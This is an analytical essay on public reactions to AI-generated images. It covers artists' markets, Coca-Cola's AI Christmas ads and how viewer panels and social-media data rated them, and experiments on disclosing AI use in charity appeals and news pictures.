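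Checking whether pictures are AI-generated is tiring even when the pictures are varied and beautiful. An illustrator who wants to draw a heron may look for a photograph to see how its legs bend, but an AI picture can look convincing and still show them wrong. She then has to check the real photographs too. In 404 Media's *Pinterest Is Drowning in a Sea of AI Slop and Auto-Moderation*, one user complains of having to "triple check my sources" for every picture. The artist Eva Toorenent cleared most AI pictures from her Pinterest recommendations by rejecting them one by one, which took a long time. Reliable labels would solve this problem without reducing the number of AI pictures.

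### How undetectable pictures can drive out human artists

A detailed drawing used to be good evidence that somebody had spent time on it. If AI can produce one that looks the same, the drawing loses its value as evidence, even when a person made it.

Suppose a buyer values a human picture at 10 and an AI picture at 2, cannot tell them apart, and knows that half of the pictures on sale are AI-made. On average a picture is worth this much to the buyer:

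½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6

The buyer will therefore pay no more than 6 for any picture. An artist who needs 7 to make a living has to leave the market, even though the buyer would have paid 8 or 9 for a picture known to be hers.

Her leaving makes things worse for everyone else, because AI pictures become a larger share of what remains. Suppose there are 100 AI pictures and 100 human ones, each by a different artist. Half of the artists need 7 and the other half need 5.

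| | Human pictures | AI pictures | Most a buyer will pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 100 | 6.00 |
| After the artists who need 7 leave | 50 | 100 | 4.67 |
| After the artists who need 5 leave | 0 | 100 | 2.00 |

The artists who need 5 could have survived at the first price but not the second. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars, where buyers who cannot recognise a bad car, or "lemon", will not pay enough for a good one.

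People who are tired of AI pictures can object to them precisely because they are indistinguishable from human work. Telling these people "you couldn't tell the difference" only repeats their complaint. Better generators would make the problem worse, as with the objection to deception.

The argument holds only if buyers care who made a picture. If a buyer values human and AI pictures equally, at 6, because they look the same, nobody is deceived and uncertainty does not lower the price. The label experiments suggest that many people do care.

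It also depends on buyers being suspicious enough to lower their offers, and many may not be. Chen and colleagues found that when people like an unlabelled picture, they usually think a human made it, whether or not one did. A buyer who does this might pay nearly 10 for an AI picture. Human artists can then keep selling at a good price, but buyers of AI pictures lose by paying for human work that nobody did. If buyers become more suspicious, they protect themselves but shift the loss to honest artists. Chen and colleagues had no data on purchases, so they present any effect on the market as a hypothesis.

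Evidence from the stock-image site cannot settle the question because its AI images were labelled. Human artists left after losing sales to images that buyers could identify as AI-generated. Goldberg and Lam think labels may help human and AI images coexist and prevent the kind of market collapse Akerlof described, but they could not test this because the labelling rule did not vary.

### Drawing live to prove it

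In Chinese online communities where people commission drawings of anime-style characters, buyers pay for an artist's labour as well as the picture, but they often cannot tell from the picture whether they got that labour. The communities' solution is a livestreamed drawing bet called an AI duidu. Shen, Carrera and colleagues (2026), in *But Can You Draw It Live?*, interviewed 17 people who had taken part in these bets.

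Someone who suspects an artist of using AI issues a public challenge. If the artist accepts, both sides often leave money with an intermediary, and the loser may have to pay two or three times the price of the commission. The artist then draws a new picture on a livestream, following the accuser's instructions. Community members watch and vote on whether the artist used AI for the disputed picture.

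The bet cannot prove how anyone made the original, because a skilled artist might still have used AI the first time, and a nervous one might draw badly in front of an audience. In the cases the interviewees described, the accuser won, the parties cancelled, or the dispute was still going on. These outcomes do not show that the accusations were usually right, since Shen and colleagues spoke to only three accused artists and warn that their sample may underrepresent cases that artists won.

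Proof of this kind can restore the signal, but producing it has a cost. Suppose an artist needs 7 per picture to stay in the market, and recording herself at work raises her price from 6 to 10. If the recording costs her 2 in time and trouble, she keeps 8 and can stay. If it costs 4, she keeps 6 and has to leave anyway. Makridis (2026), in *Creative Work In The Age Of Generative AI*, argues that if audiences value human-made work, credible provenance becomes economically important as well as culturally desirable.

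### Is hostility growing?

Pew has tracked American adults' opinion of AI in general by repeating the same question. In 2022, 38% said they were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That figure was 52% in the summer of 2023, and Rogelberg reports that it was also 52% in August 2026. Almost all of the rise therefore came in the months after the release of ChatGPT, and concern has stayed about the same since.

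The question also covers AI as a whole, including job losses and medicine. Pew's question about a painting that turns out to be AI-made would be a much better measure of hostility to AI pictures if Pew asked it again. Until someone repeats a question like that, there is no good evidence on whether this hostility is rising, falling or steady. The popularity of the word "slop" is not good evidence either, because people may only have found a better name for something they already disliked.

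Use of the tools has grown. In the first week of ChatGPT's new image generator in March 2025, users made more than 700 million images, according to OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap. By September 2026, users were making more than 3 billion images a week with OpenAI's models. On CGTrader, a marketplace for 3D models, AI-generated models made up 24.1% of uploads in the latest month, up from about 14.8% a year earlier.

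People can use AI image generators more without becoming less hostile to AI images. Someone can enjoy turning a photo of their dog into a cartoon and still not want to see other people's dog cartoons. Li and Banks suggest that people who despise slop in their feeds may be tempted to make it themselves when a platform pays for popular posts.

No published study appears to have separated fatigue from a general distrust of AI. Most of the label experiments measure a reaction only once, sometimes to a single picture, so they cannot distinguish the two. Surveys that only ask people whether they are tired of AI have the same limitation, since someone who distrusts the technology is likely to say yes.

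Researchers could show some participants five AI pictures and others a hundred, in one style or in many, and then ask everyone to rate the same new pictures without labels. If boredom causes the hostility, ratings should fall most among people who saw a hundred pictures in one style, including their ratings of human work in that style. If distrust causes it, the number of pictures should matter little, and ratings should fall when the researchers add an AI label. Measuring distrust beforehand would show whether people who had no objection to AI also grew tired of its pictures.

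Li and Banks, however, ask whether AI content might gradually change what people expect, so that pictures that once seemed uncanny become unremarkable. If so, more AI images would eventually lead to fewer complaints.

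## Coca-Cola's three Christmas campaigns

In 2024 Coca-Cola released an AI remake of "Holidays Are Coming", a 1995 television ad in which a convoy of red trucks drives through the snow. It released another in 2025, so the public had two Christmases to get used to AI-made ads before the company switched to live-action films for its American campaign in 2026.

Critics online attacked both remakes, while companies that test ads on panels of viewers mostly reported that people loved them. Because the ads were videos, viewers could also spot faults in movement, but the complaints were otherwise much like those about still pictures.

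### The two remakes

Three AI studios each made a version of the 1995 ad for the 2024 campaign, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated 'Holidays Are Coming' Coca-Cola ad looks festive but feels artificial*. The main version displayed "Created with Real Magic AI" in small text near the start. MediaPost's *Not Everyone Hated That AI-Generated Coca-Cola Holiday Ad* describes this notice as easy to miss and quotes one of the top YouTube comments, which called the ad "the most soulless commercial possible". Coca-Cola later hid the comments.

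Many of the complaints in 2024 were about workmanship. Newser's *Coca-Cola Doubles Down on AI Holiday Ads*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, mentions truck wheels that didn't turn and people with unsettling, plastic-looking faces. In the 2025 version the wheels turned, and most of the characters were animals. According to The Grocer, Coca-Cola also posted a making-of video in which two AI-generated voices, chatting as if on a podcast, said that five AI specialists had produced and refined more than 70,000 clips in 30 days. Pratik Thakar, Coca-Cola's head of generative AI, said that people had criticised the craftsmanship the year before and that it was now "ten times better".

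People still complained. John (2025), in *Everybody's talking about the controversial Coca-Cola Christmas ad*, wrote that the truck had a different shape in every frame, a flaw that better software could fix. Other critics had objections that went beyond technical flaws. The founder of a Kenyan media company told her LinkedIn followers that technology can copy visuals but not feeling, and a video editor said that AI on this scale just makes brands "look cheap to me".

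The campaign's theme probably increased the hostility. In Coca-Cola's *Coca‑Cola Refreshes Givers of the Season, Embraces AI-Powered Storytelling* (2025), Islam ElDessouky, who runs the company's creative strategy, says the campaign embodies a commitment to "authentic human connection". Someone who doesn't mind AI-made ads for car tyres could still find it odd to celebrate human connection with a film that has so few humans in it or behind it.

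Coca-Cola disputed that description. Thakar said people had led the creative work and real musicians had performed the soundtrack. The 2025 campaign also included "A Holiday Memory", a film Food Dive describes as more traditional, about a busy mother decorating for Christmas. Coca-Cola's Christmas advertising therefore already included real people before 2026.

### The 2026 films and the reasons for them

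On 19 November 2026, the trade publication Marketing Dive reported that Coca-Cola had turned away from generative AI after a backlash (Kelly, 2026, *Coca-Cola pivots from divisive AI-generated ads for holiday campaign*). The new films, called "Enjoy Joy", show friends and families enjoying the season together, with one version for American viewers in general and another for Hispanic viewers. *Coca-Cola and Hershey focus on human connection for holidays* (Crawford, 2026) calls the return to live action "a notable change in direction".

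Coca-Cola did not give the backlash as its reason, and its announcement, *It's Beginning to Look a Lot Like Coca‑Cola* (2026), mentions neither AI nor the criticism. In it, Stacy Jackson, a vice president for the brand in North America, talks about "staying true to what people have always loved about the brand". The year before, when the trucks were made with AI, ElDessouky had said much the same.

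*Coca-Cola renuncia a la IA en su anuncio de Navidad* (2026), in the Spanish marketing magazine Reason Why, reports that Coca-Cola did without an AI ad this time after the public's lukewarm response to the earlier ones. This explanation comes from the magazine's journalists, who quote nobody at the company giving that reason.

The journalists may well be right about the backlash. In November 2025 ElDessouky was still telling Food Dive, "We're going to keep going at it", so something changed within the year. But the backlash wasn't the only possible cause. The lead agency also changed, from VML for the 2025 campaign to Ogilvy, part of the same group, for the 2026 ad. And a third remake would have had little novelty. The announcement covers only the United States, so we can't tell from it whether Coca-Cola has dropped AI from its Christmas advertising everywhere.

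Coca-Cola hasn't dropped AI from the rest of its marketing. In June 2026 it announced "José vs. Mourinho", a series of AI-powered debates for the football World Cup with more than 200 clips (Coca-Cola, 2026). In October, its Fanta brand released an AI-made Halloween ad, which Foley (2026) panned in *Fanta's AI slop Halloween advert is a real horror show*. If the backlash did change Coca-Cola's mind, the company may have concluded only that AI doesn't suit Christmas.

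### What the viewer panels measured

System1, whose results are the most widely quoted, shows an ad to a panel of viewers and asks them to pick the picture that matches how they feel. The choices are seven basic emotions and neutral. System1 gives each emotion a positive or negative weight and converts the result into a star rating, which, according to System1's *Test Your Ad*, predicts long-term growth in market share.

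Both of the AI versions that System1 tested scored 5.9 stars, the highest possible rating. In the 2024 test, only 3% of viewers felt contempt, and no other negative emotion appeared in the results. Coca-Cola's own tests were also favorable, and ElDessouky called the 2025 version "one of our top-tested ads in history, period".

But System1 had not told the 2024 panel that the ad was AI-made. Andrew Tindall, one of its senior executives, told MediaPost that to these viewers "it was just another Coca-Cola ad", though at least one of them wrote that it looked AI-generated. Like the favourite pictures Alexander's readers picked, the rating therefore mostly reflects what people like when they don't know the source. It doesn't show how the same people would feel about the film if they knew.

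It is less clear whether the 2025 panel knew the ad was made with AI. The Grocer reports that the ad carried the same on-screen notice as the year before, but System1's *AI or No AI, Coke Gets the Christmas Love* praises Coca-Cola for not mentioning AI in the ad. Either the panel saw a version without the notice, or System1 overlooked it, in which case many viewers probably did too. A few panellists criticised the use of AI in their comments, but most did not mention it. System1 concludes that AI "doesn't hurt ordinary viewers' enjoyment of the ad at all". That conclusion is too strong, because nobody measured how much the same viewers would have enjoyed the ad if they had believed animators made it.

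The star rating also has a ceiling. The original "Holidays Are Coming" scored 5.9 in 2023, according to LBB (2023), so all three films received the top mark. Only about 1% of ads reach five stars, so the remakes were very popular, but the panel could have liked the original a good deal more without the rating showing it.

Much of that popularity came from the original ad. The remakes kept Santa, the trucks, the snow and the song, and MediaPost suggests that some viewers may not have noticed the ad was new. System1 attributes most of the popularity to these familiar elements. A company that used AI to advertise an unknown drink would not have thirty years of affection to rely on.

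System1 sells these tests, and its article on the 2025 ad ends with an invitation to try one. Other companies in the same business found similar results, which makes a fluke unlikely:

- iSpot tested "Silver Santa", another 2024 version, on American viewers. 68% said they were likely to buy the product, 8 percentage points above the norm for soft drink ads, and 8% of the sentiment in their comments leaned negative.
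- RED C (2025) ranked Coca-Cola first among British Christmas ads for the second year running.
- Zappi's *Emotional Ads, Classic Characters and AI* (2025) lists the 2025 remake among the year's top performers.

iSpot found that viewers aged 16 to 20 were less enthusiastic than older ones. This fits the American surveys in which young adults are the most hostile to AI pictures, but it has a simpler explanation too. Nobody under 21 saw the 1995 ad when it was new, so the youngest viewers had less to feel nostalgic about.

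One tester, the advertising analytics company DAIVID, disagreed. Search Engine Journal's *Coca-Cola's AI Holiday Campaign Fails To Engage Viewers Emotionally* (2024) reports that DAIVID scored the 2024 remakes below the industry norm for intense positive emotions. They did especially badly on warmth compared with a 2020 version of the ad. DAIVID's Ian Forrester concluded that viewers could to some degree tell that the images were synthetic, and that this weakened their effect.

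DAIVID's scores, however, came from software that predicts how an ad will make people feel, not from viewers, so they are poor evidence of what anyone noticed. The films also differed in more than the use of AI. The 2020 version opens with a boy ringing a bell, while most of the remakes open with snowy landscapes, and people usually attract more attention than scenery. The remakes scored two to three times the average for craving, but probably because they showed somebody opening a cold bottle of Coke rather than because they were made with AI.

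### Why the social media figures disagree

The people who posted about these ads were self-selected, and many had heard that AI made them. Advertising professionals and artists, who have their own reasons to dislike AI-made ads, were prominent among the critics in 2024. Viewers who enjoyed the ad on television had little reason to post about it.

The most lopsided figure comes from YouTube, where the 2025 ad had an estimated 160,000 dislikes against 10,000 likes, according to the student newspaper article *Coca-Cola's Second AI-Generated Ad Draws Criticism* (Kim, 2025). The dislike figure is an outside estimate because YouTube doesn't publish dislikes. Even an exact count would cover only people who went to the video and clicked like or dislike, and some of them went because they had read that the ad was terrible.

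Media-monitoring companies try to do better by collecting posts from many places and sorting them with software, but their results for the 2025 campaign differed widely.

| Source of the figures | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Sprout Social, earlier report | 61% | not given |
| Sprout Social, later report | 37% | not given |
| CARMA, before the launch | 23.8% | 31.4% |
| CARMA, after the launch | 10.2% | 32% |
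| Truescope | not given | 1.5% |

The two Sprout Social figures look like evidence that opinion turned against the ad. Decision Marketing's *Coke AI ad triggers mass debate but most still love it* (2025) reported the first, which covered 38,752 messages. The second appears in a blog post, *Coca-Cola Leads 2025 Christmas Ads Conversation Despite Mixed Reception*, and covers nearly 50,000 posts up to 18 November. But a simple calculation shows that a change of opinion cannot explain the whole drop:

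61% of 38,752 ≈ 23,600 positive messages

37% of 50,000 = 18,500 positive posts

The number of positive posts could not have fallen by 5,000 if the second collection included everything in the first. Even if every new post had been hostile, 23,600 of the 50,000 posts, or 47%, would still have been positive. So Sprout Social must have changed which posts it collected or how it sorted them, or one of the reports is wrong. The 37% figure is the less reliable one, since it comes from a little-known blog. The positive share for the John Lewis department store's ad changed little between the same two reports, from 87% to 83%.

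Marketing-Interactive's *Coca-Cola's 2025 AI-driven holiday ad draws mixed reactions* (2025) reports CARMA figures showing that the positive share of mentions more than halved after the launch, while the negative share hardly changed. Either finding alone could mislead, because almost all of the lost positive share went to posts that were neither positive nor negative, which rose from 44.8% to 57.8% of the total. Some of these posts may only have passed on news of the controversy.

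Percentages also don't show how many posts there were. If there had been 1,000 posts before the launch and 5,000 after it, then at CARMA's rates positive posts would have risen from 238 to 510 and negative ones from 314 to 1,600. Negative posts would have grown about fivefold even though their share barely moved.

Truescope, another monitoring company quoted in the same article, classed 93.8% of discussions as neutral, 3.1% as mixed and 1.5% as negative. The remaining 1.5% suggested that the controversy was a deliberate publicity stunt. Sorting 65 posts into groups of 61, 2, 1 and 1 would give the same percentages. Truescope may have used a larger sample that divided in the same proportions, but without the number of posts, readers cannot rule out that only a single post was negative.

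Sorting comments into positive and negative is difficult in any case. The YouTube comment about the "soulless" commercial began by saying there was nothing like celebrating the spirit of Christmas, and a program that misses sarcasm could count those words in the ad's favour. A post that admires the animals but laments the lost jobs doesn't clearly fit either category.

The panel results and the social media posts do not really contradict each other. If, hypothetically, ten million people saw the ad and 50,000 of them posted hostile comments, that would be one viewer in 200. The rest could have enjoyed it as much as System1's panel did. But the posts show how people reacted when they knew the ad was AI-generated, which the panel results mostly do not. The posts cannot show how common that reaction would be if every viewer knew.

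### The test that is missing

A tester could find out with a label experiment, by clearly telling a random half of the panel before the film starts that AI made it, then asking everyone the same questions. Neither Coca-Cola nor System1 appears to have published such a test.

It would need a fairly large panel. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, is:

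people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here *d* is the effect size. An effect of 0.2, about what some label experiments found for liking, would require 16 / 0.04 = 400 viewers in each half. A moderate effect of 0.5 would require only 64. The tester would also need a scale with more room for high scores than System1's stars. The questions would have to cover Coca-Cola as well as the film, because a viewer could like the animals just as much after hearing that AI was used and still think less of the company.

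In the closest published experiments, researchers told people that a brand had used AI and measured what they thought of it. Brüns and Meißner, in *Do you create your content yourself?* (2024), found that people saw a brand as less authentic and responded worse to it when they learned that it used generative AI for its social media posts. The reaction was milder when AI helped the staff than when it replaced them. In *The Impact of Visual Generative AI on Advertising Effectiveness*, Lee, Todri and colleagues found that ads created entirely by AI could outperform human-made ones, but that disclosing AI's role made them less effective. These results fit the Coca-Cola case well, where viewers enjoy the ad but some turn against it when they learn that AI made it. Neither study used a famous ad that people already loved, and such an ad might provoke a milder reaction or a stronger one.

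The reason a company gives for using AI can matter too. In a 2025 experiment, the penalty for using AI disappeared when the stated motive was to protect people's privacy, but remained when it was to save money. So people in such cases seem to be reacting at least partly to the advertiser's motives. An AI-made face can benefit a real person by sparing them from appearing in public, whereas saving a photographer's fee mainly benefits the company.

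Coca-Cola could not say it used AI to protect anyone's privacy, since its film was about trucks and polar bears. Its marketing chief, Manolo Arroyo, said that AI was quicker and cheaper, and that the 2025 campaign took about a month instead of a year. The official announcement gave more attractive reasons, such as greater creative control and different versions for different audiences. But critics mostly heard, or assumed, that the company wanted to save time and money. Marketing-Interactive reports that many were frustrated that cost-cutting seemed to come before artistic quality. The experiment suggests that saying less about cost might have helped, but only if people believed the other reasons.

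Tindall drew a different lesson from the 2024 test, telling MediaPost that a low-key use of AI "might be the way to go" to avoid negative reactions. This would probably work, since people cannot object to something they haven't noticed, but it conflicts with surveys in which large majorities want companies to disclose AI content. A notice that viewers are likely to miss is technically a disclosure, but it leaves most of them uninformed and may add to the objection about deception if they find out later.

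### McDonald's and Valentino

Coca-Cola kept its AI ads on the air through two rounds of criticism, while McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-made Christmas ad within days of releasing it in December 2025. The two companies' ads had little in common apart from AI, though Stocktwits' *Coca-Cola And McDonald's Learn The Hard Way* presents the companies as having made the same mistake.

The McDonald's ad called Christmas "the most terrible time of the year", showed one festive disaster after another, and suggested hiding in a restaurant until it was over. Many viewers disliked the message as well as the pictures, and the ad wasn't based on an older one that people already loved. A human-made film with the same script might have annoyed people too, so the ad's withdrawal is by itself weak evidence about how people react to AI.

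The fashion house Valentino faced similar complaints that month over a surreal AI video for a handbag. Valentino had labelled the video as AI-made, but commenters still called it cheap and lazy. Disclosure addresses complaints about deception, but not the objection that a brand charging luxury prices should pay for human work. A high price may even strengthen that objection, since buyers of an expensive handbag are partly paying for somebody's skill and time.

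### Sales

ElDessouky told Food Dive that Coca-Cola was continuing with AI partly because of "the business results", but gave no figures. The closest thing to public evidence that the ads raised sales is iSpot's finding about purchase intent, but people who say in a survey that they are likely to buy a Coke may have planned to anyway. Nothing published shows that the backlash reduced sales either.

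Even complete sales figures would be hard to interpret, because Coca-Cola's Christmas sales also depend on prices, shop promotions and what its competitors do, and the same campaign included truck tours and other films. To isolate the effect of AI, the company could show the remake in some randomly chosen cities and the original in others, then compare sales. To isolate the effect of people knowing about the AI, it would have to show the same remake everywhere and make the notice prominent in only half the cities, although news coverage of the AI would reach both halves.

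If the films were cheap enough, the savings might have made up for a small loss of sales. Coca-Cola has not revealed what they cost, so outsiders cannot work out how many lost customers the savings would have covered.

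## Charity appeals and news articles: what happens to the message

Charities and news outlets have more to lose from using AI-generated images than Coca-Cola, whose customers can dislike how it made its Christmas ad and still enjoy the drink. Charities and news outlets often use pictures to convince people that something is true, for example that children in Sudan are going hungry. A reader who learns that AI made the picture may wonder whether the organisation made up other things too.

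In March 2026 David Girling and Deborah Adesina of the University of East Anglia published *Artificial Authenticity*, a study of 171 AI-generated images from the campaigns of 17 organisations, including Amnesty International, Plan International and WWF. Nearly 70% of the images imitated photographs. Poverty was the most common theme, with 51 images, many showing children. Many of the 171 images also repeated old stereotypes about poverty and race, according to Civil Society's *Rise in AI ‘poverty porn’ hurting charity sector, research warns* (2026).

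### What people wrote about the campaigns

Girling and Adesina also analysed more than 400 public comments on these campaigns. Only 80, fewer than one in five, discussed the humanitarian issue. Another 141 were about the ethics of AI or whether the pictures were authentic, and 122 criticised the pictures' technical quality. *Artificial authenticity*, a summary by the British charity network Bond, says that all the other commenters were debating the pictures. This is a slight overstatement, because the three counts add up to 343, which leaves more than 50 comments in none of these groups.

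The organisations had labelled 85% of the images as AI-generated, but people still criticised them. A label can even attract criticism, because people who object to AI then know that it was used. When a campaign had not disclosed its use of AI, commenters investigated whether the pictures were real and ignored the charity's work.

The 85% figure probably makes charities look more open than they are, because researchers can only collect AI images that somebody has identified, and labelled ones are the easiest to find. In October 2025, a *Guardian* investigation found that major charities had raised money with unlabelled AI images of people in poverty (cited in Bracegirdle, 2026, *Charities Are Using AI Images. Most Haven't Told Anyone*).

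WWF Denmark attracted a different complaint when it used AI images to promote sustainability. Commenters who knew how much energy AI uses called this "ecocidal". They were accusing the charity of hypocrisy, because they thought it was doing what it campaigned against. A better picture or a clearer label would not answer that objection.

Some commenters approved of AI images because they spare vulnerable people from appearing in campaigns. A survivor of abuse may find posing for a photographer distressing, and a child cannot properly consent to appearing in a famine appeal. But the study found that donors often reject such images because they want to see a real person. A charity can also protect someone's identity without AI. *New research and free guidelines for fundraisers using AI-generated imagery* (Bracegirdle, 2026) describes an animated film about a survivor of domestic abuse, who helped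 shape it and stayed anonymous. Bracegirdle's company made the film and sells others like it, so she has an interest in recommending them.

We cannot tell from these comments whether the charities lost donations. Suppose 100 of the people who see an appeal would normally donate. If an AI picture puts off 40 of them and they leave without commenting, the comments look the same as if it had put off nobody. Someone can also complain about a picture and still give. The study did not compare these comments with those on ordinary charity photographs, which people were criticising long before image generators existed. Perhaps few people discuss the cause under those photographs either.

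Charities' own decisions are slightly better evidence that something went wrong. Bracegirdle's company surveyed 116 people who work in communications and fundraising for British charities. Nineteen said their organisations were using AI images, and 18 said theirs had tried them and stopped. Bracegirdle suggests that the problems outweighed the benefits for those 18 organisations. They may also have stopped because their managers were nervous or the pictures were poor.

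### Donations after appeals with AI images

Charity Right, a British charity that provides school meals, tested AI images on real donors during Ramadan in 2023. Its advertisements on Meta's platforms showed some people a photograph of a girl in Sudan and others an AI-generated version of the same scene, with the same wording and budget. Abbas (2025), in *Charity Right*, reports that the AI images and the photographs raised almost the same amount.

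Charity Right's own account, *AI vs team*, nevertheless declares the photograph the winner because it attracted more clicks. The two accounts can both be right, since one is based on money and the other on clicks. But Abbas also says that Meta displayed the AI images considerably more often, so its software may have shown them to different kinds of people. The result is encouraging for charities that want to save money, but it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment would provide.

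The donors in this test did not know that some of the images were AI-made. When the charity revealed this afterwards and asked Reddit users what they thought, some liked the savings and others called the pictures dishonest. Knowing about the AI might therefore have changed the result, as it does in experiments with labelled art.

*Consumer Responses to AI-Generated Charitable Giving Ads* (Arango, Singaraju and Niininen, 2023) reports three experiments with AI-generated faces of children. People were less willing to donate when they knew that a face was AI-generated. They felt less empathy for the child and expected to feel less guilty if they gave nothing. This reaction is understandable, though a little odd, because the money would still feed real children, and even when the photograph is real, a donation rarely goes to the child it shows.

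Baek, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Effect of disclosing AI-generated content on prosocial advertising evaluation*, also measured what people did with money. In their first experiment, 226 Americans saw a charity advertisement with an AI-generated picture of someone in need. Half also saw a statement that AI had generated the advertisement. Those who saw the statement rated the advertisement's credibility at 3.56 out of 7, compared with 4.19 among those who did not, an effect size of just under 0.4.

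In the third experiment, 180 people saw an advertisement for WWF with an AI-generated picture. The caption attributed it either to artificial intelligence or, falsely, to "a professional wildlife photographer". Participants then had a chance of winning a $2 bonus and said how much of it they would give to WWF. On average, they offered $1.61 when the caption credited a photographer and $1.20, about a quarter less, when it credited AI.

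But those amounts don't fit the other figures in the paper. If everyone gives between $0 and $2, the amounts are as spread out as possible when each person gives either everything or nothing. To reach an average of $1.61 in that way, 80.5% of people would have to give $2 and the rest nothing. The standard deviation would then be:

√(1.61 × (2 − 1.61)) ≈ $0.79

Baek and colleagues report $1.35, which is impossible, so at least one of the figures is wrong. The difference in donations was only just statistically significant. The credibility ratings in the same experiment are stronger evidence, since they fell from 5.54 to 4.59, an effect size of about 0.7. Some of that gap may come from the caption crediting a professional photographer, which could have raised people's opinion of the advertisement while the AI caption lowered it.

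In a Facebook experiment, a note saying that AI had generated the image in an appeal reduced clicks by about 25%. Both groups saw the same appeal and image, but only one group saw the note. The experiment was the first in a series that Zhao, Zhou and Chen published in 2026, which the fundraising professor Russell James summarises in MarketSmart's *1 Fundraising finding*. If 24 in every 10,000 people would otherwise have clicked, roughly the rate for Charity Right's photograph, this would leave 18. People who don't click are unlikely to donate through that advertisement, though a click doesn't guarantee a donation.

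Surveys also find that AI-generated images make some people reluctant to donate, although the wording of the question can exaggerate this. *Wise Giving Wednesday*, a bulletin from the charity evaluator Give.org, reports that 55% of participants would be discouraged from giving by an appeal with AI-generated images if they knew that no staff member had checked its accuracy. Many people would presumably hesitate over an unchecked appeal with ordinary photographs too. When the same survey asked more generally about charities using AI in their materials, 57% of millennials reacted positively.

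An obviously artificial picture, such as a cartoon, may do less damage because it doesn't imply that its subject exists. *How AI might help nonprofits* (University of Cincinnati, 2025) describes research in which people saw an AI-generated cartoon of children cuddling cats, with the slogan "Save a Bird, Adopt a Cat". They could tell it was artificial but found it funny, and one of the researchers said the humour mattered more. This agrees with Bond's advice to avoid AI images that look like photographs, which attracted the most criticism in the East Anglia study.

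### Written appeals

People also object to AI in charity letters. In *AI helps until you say it does*, Niu, Wang and colleagues tested fundraising letters written by AI and by people, including some written by one and edited by the other. All of them increased donations by similar amounts when participants didn't know AI was involved. When the letters disclosed it, the increase disappeared, even if a person had written the letter and AI had only edited it.

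Zhao and colleagues similarly found that people were less willing to donate when they read that a charity's appeal was written by AI rather than by its staff. These readers thought the charity was less sincere and more interested in financial targets than in helping people. Donations also fell when a description of the charity mentioned that it used AI for routine tasks such as deciding whom to ask for money. That comparison involved no AI pictures or text, so people must have been reacting to what the use of AI suggested about the charity.

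But labels don't weaken every kind of message. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) tested messages about public policies and found no evidence that an AI label made them less persuasive, although nearly 95% of participants who saw an AI or human label believed it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) reported an experiment with a representative sample of 3,861 people, in which an AI label made a news article about a proposed policy seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that.

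A likely reason for the difference is that readers can judge an argument for themselves. The argument that a tax would reduce traffic by making driving more expensive is equally good whoever wrote it. But readers of a charity's letter have to trust the sender, both about what is happening far away and about how it will spend their money.

### Whether an explanation helps

A charity that discloses its use of AI can lose fewer donations if it explains why it used it. Zhao and colleagues found that the loss disappeared when a charity said it used AI "to reduce costs and provide more help for children". *Mitigating the Negative Effect of AI Disclosure on Donation Behavior* (2026), a set of four studies from Jinan University, found a weaker effect. People were less willing to donate when they learned that AI had designed an appeal, because they suspected the charity of trying to manipulate them.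 The drop was significantly smaller when the charity explained that AI reduced its overheads, though this also depended on the size of the organisation.

Unlike Coca-Cola, a charity can spend the money it saves by using AI-generated images on the people it helps. But giving this as its reason might not persuade people if the charity already has a reputation for wasting money.

Arango and colleagues tested giving potential donors an ethical reason for using AI images. According to New Neuromarketing's *From Pixels to Emotion or Fake it Till You Make It*, the most successful wording was "AI-generated image. Help us protect children's privacy". It increased willingness to donate, but not to the level for real photographs. In emergencies such as disaster relief, where a charity may have no time to take photographs, AI images did about as well as real ones. So people seem to accept AI images more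 readily when a charity has little choice but to use them.

In four studies reported in *Can AI-Generated Ads With Future Predictions Drive Higher Donations Than Human-Created Ads?*, Song and Song (2026) found that people generally considered AI-generated donation ads less credible than human-made ones and were less willing to donate after seeing them. But when the ads included concrete predictions about the future, the AI-generated ones did better. This may be because people think computers are good at forecasting, so using AI in the appeal seems appropriate.

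Donors may also expect more from a charity than from a company. In the last of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, people could pay whatever they chose for a canvas bag. Some paid a children's charity directly, and others paid a company that passed the money on to one. Disclosing that the campaign used AI reduced payments to the charity but not to the company. James compares this to finding out that a friend has used AI to write to you. However, other experiments have found that disclosure harms commercial advertising too.

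### One news article with four pictures

News outlets ask readers to trust them. In *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, a working paper in a University of Warwick series, Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) measured trust by offering readers a newsletter. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out an interesting result afterwards and present it as what they had been looking for.

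The 2,870 British participants all read the same real article about protests in California, from the website The Conversation. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four versions. Two had the original news agency photograph, one with the agency's credit and one with no caption. The other two had a closely matched DALL·E image, one with a caption saying it was AI-generated and one with no caption. Participants then chose whether to ask for the outlet's weekly newsletter. Afterwards they had to say whether the picture was AI-generated, with no "unsure" option, and rate the outlet.

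| Picture | Asked for the newsletter | Said the picture was AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph, no caption | 36.5% | 47.2% |
| Photograph with agency credit | 39.3% | 42.9% |
| AI image, no caption | 37.0% | 45.8% |
| AI image with AI label | 37.2% | 51.6% |

Neither the AI image nor the label significantly changed the number of people who asked for the newsletter. The experiment could rule out average changes of more than about 5.5 to 8 percentage points, but not smaller ones that might still matter to a popular website, such as losing two subscribers in every hundred.

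The last column shows a possible reason why so little happened. Nearly half of the people who saw the real photograph without a credit thought it was AI-generated, slightly more than those who saw the unlabelled AI image. Even when a caption labelled the image as AI-generated, only about half gave the right answer. Participants spent an average of more than a minute and a half on the page, long enough to read the caption, but many evidently ignored or forgot it.

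Participants also rated the outlet's accuracy, trustworthiness and overall quality. The average rating hardly differed between the four versions, except that people who saw the labelled AI image rated the outlet significantly lower than those who saw the credited photograph. This comparison is the most relevant one for an outlet that intends to be open about its pictures, because only these two versions tell readers where the picture came from.

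### What the readers believed

The differences were much larger when Adena and colleagues compared people by whether they believed the picture was AI-generated. Those who did were about 10 percentage points less likely to ask for the newsletter and thought less of the outlet, even if they had seen the real photograph.

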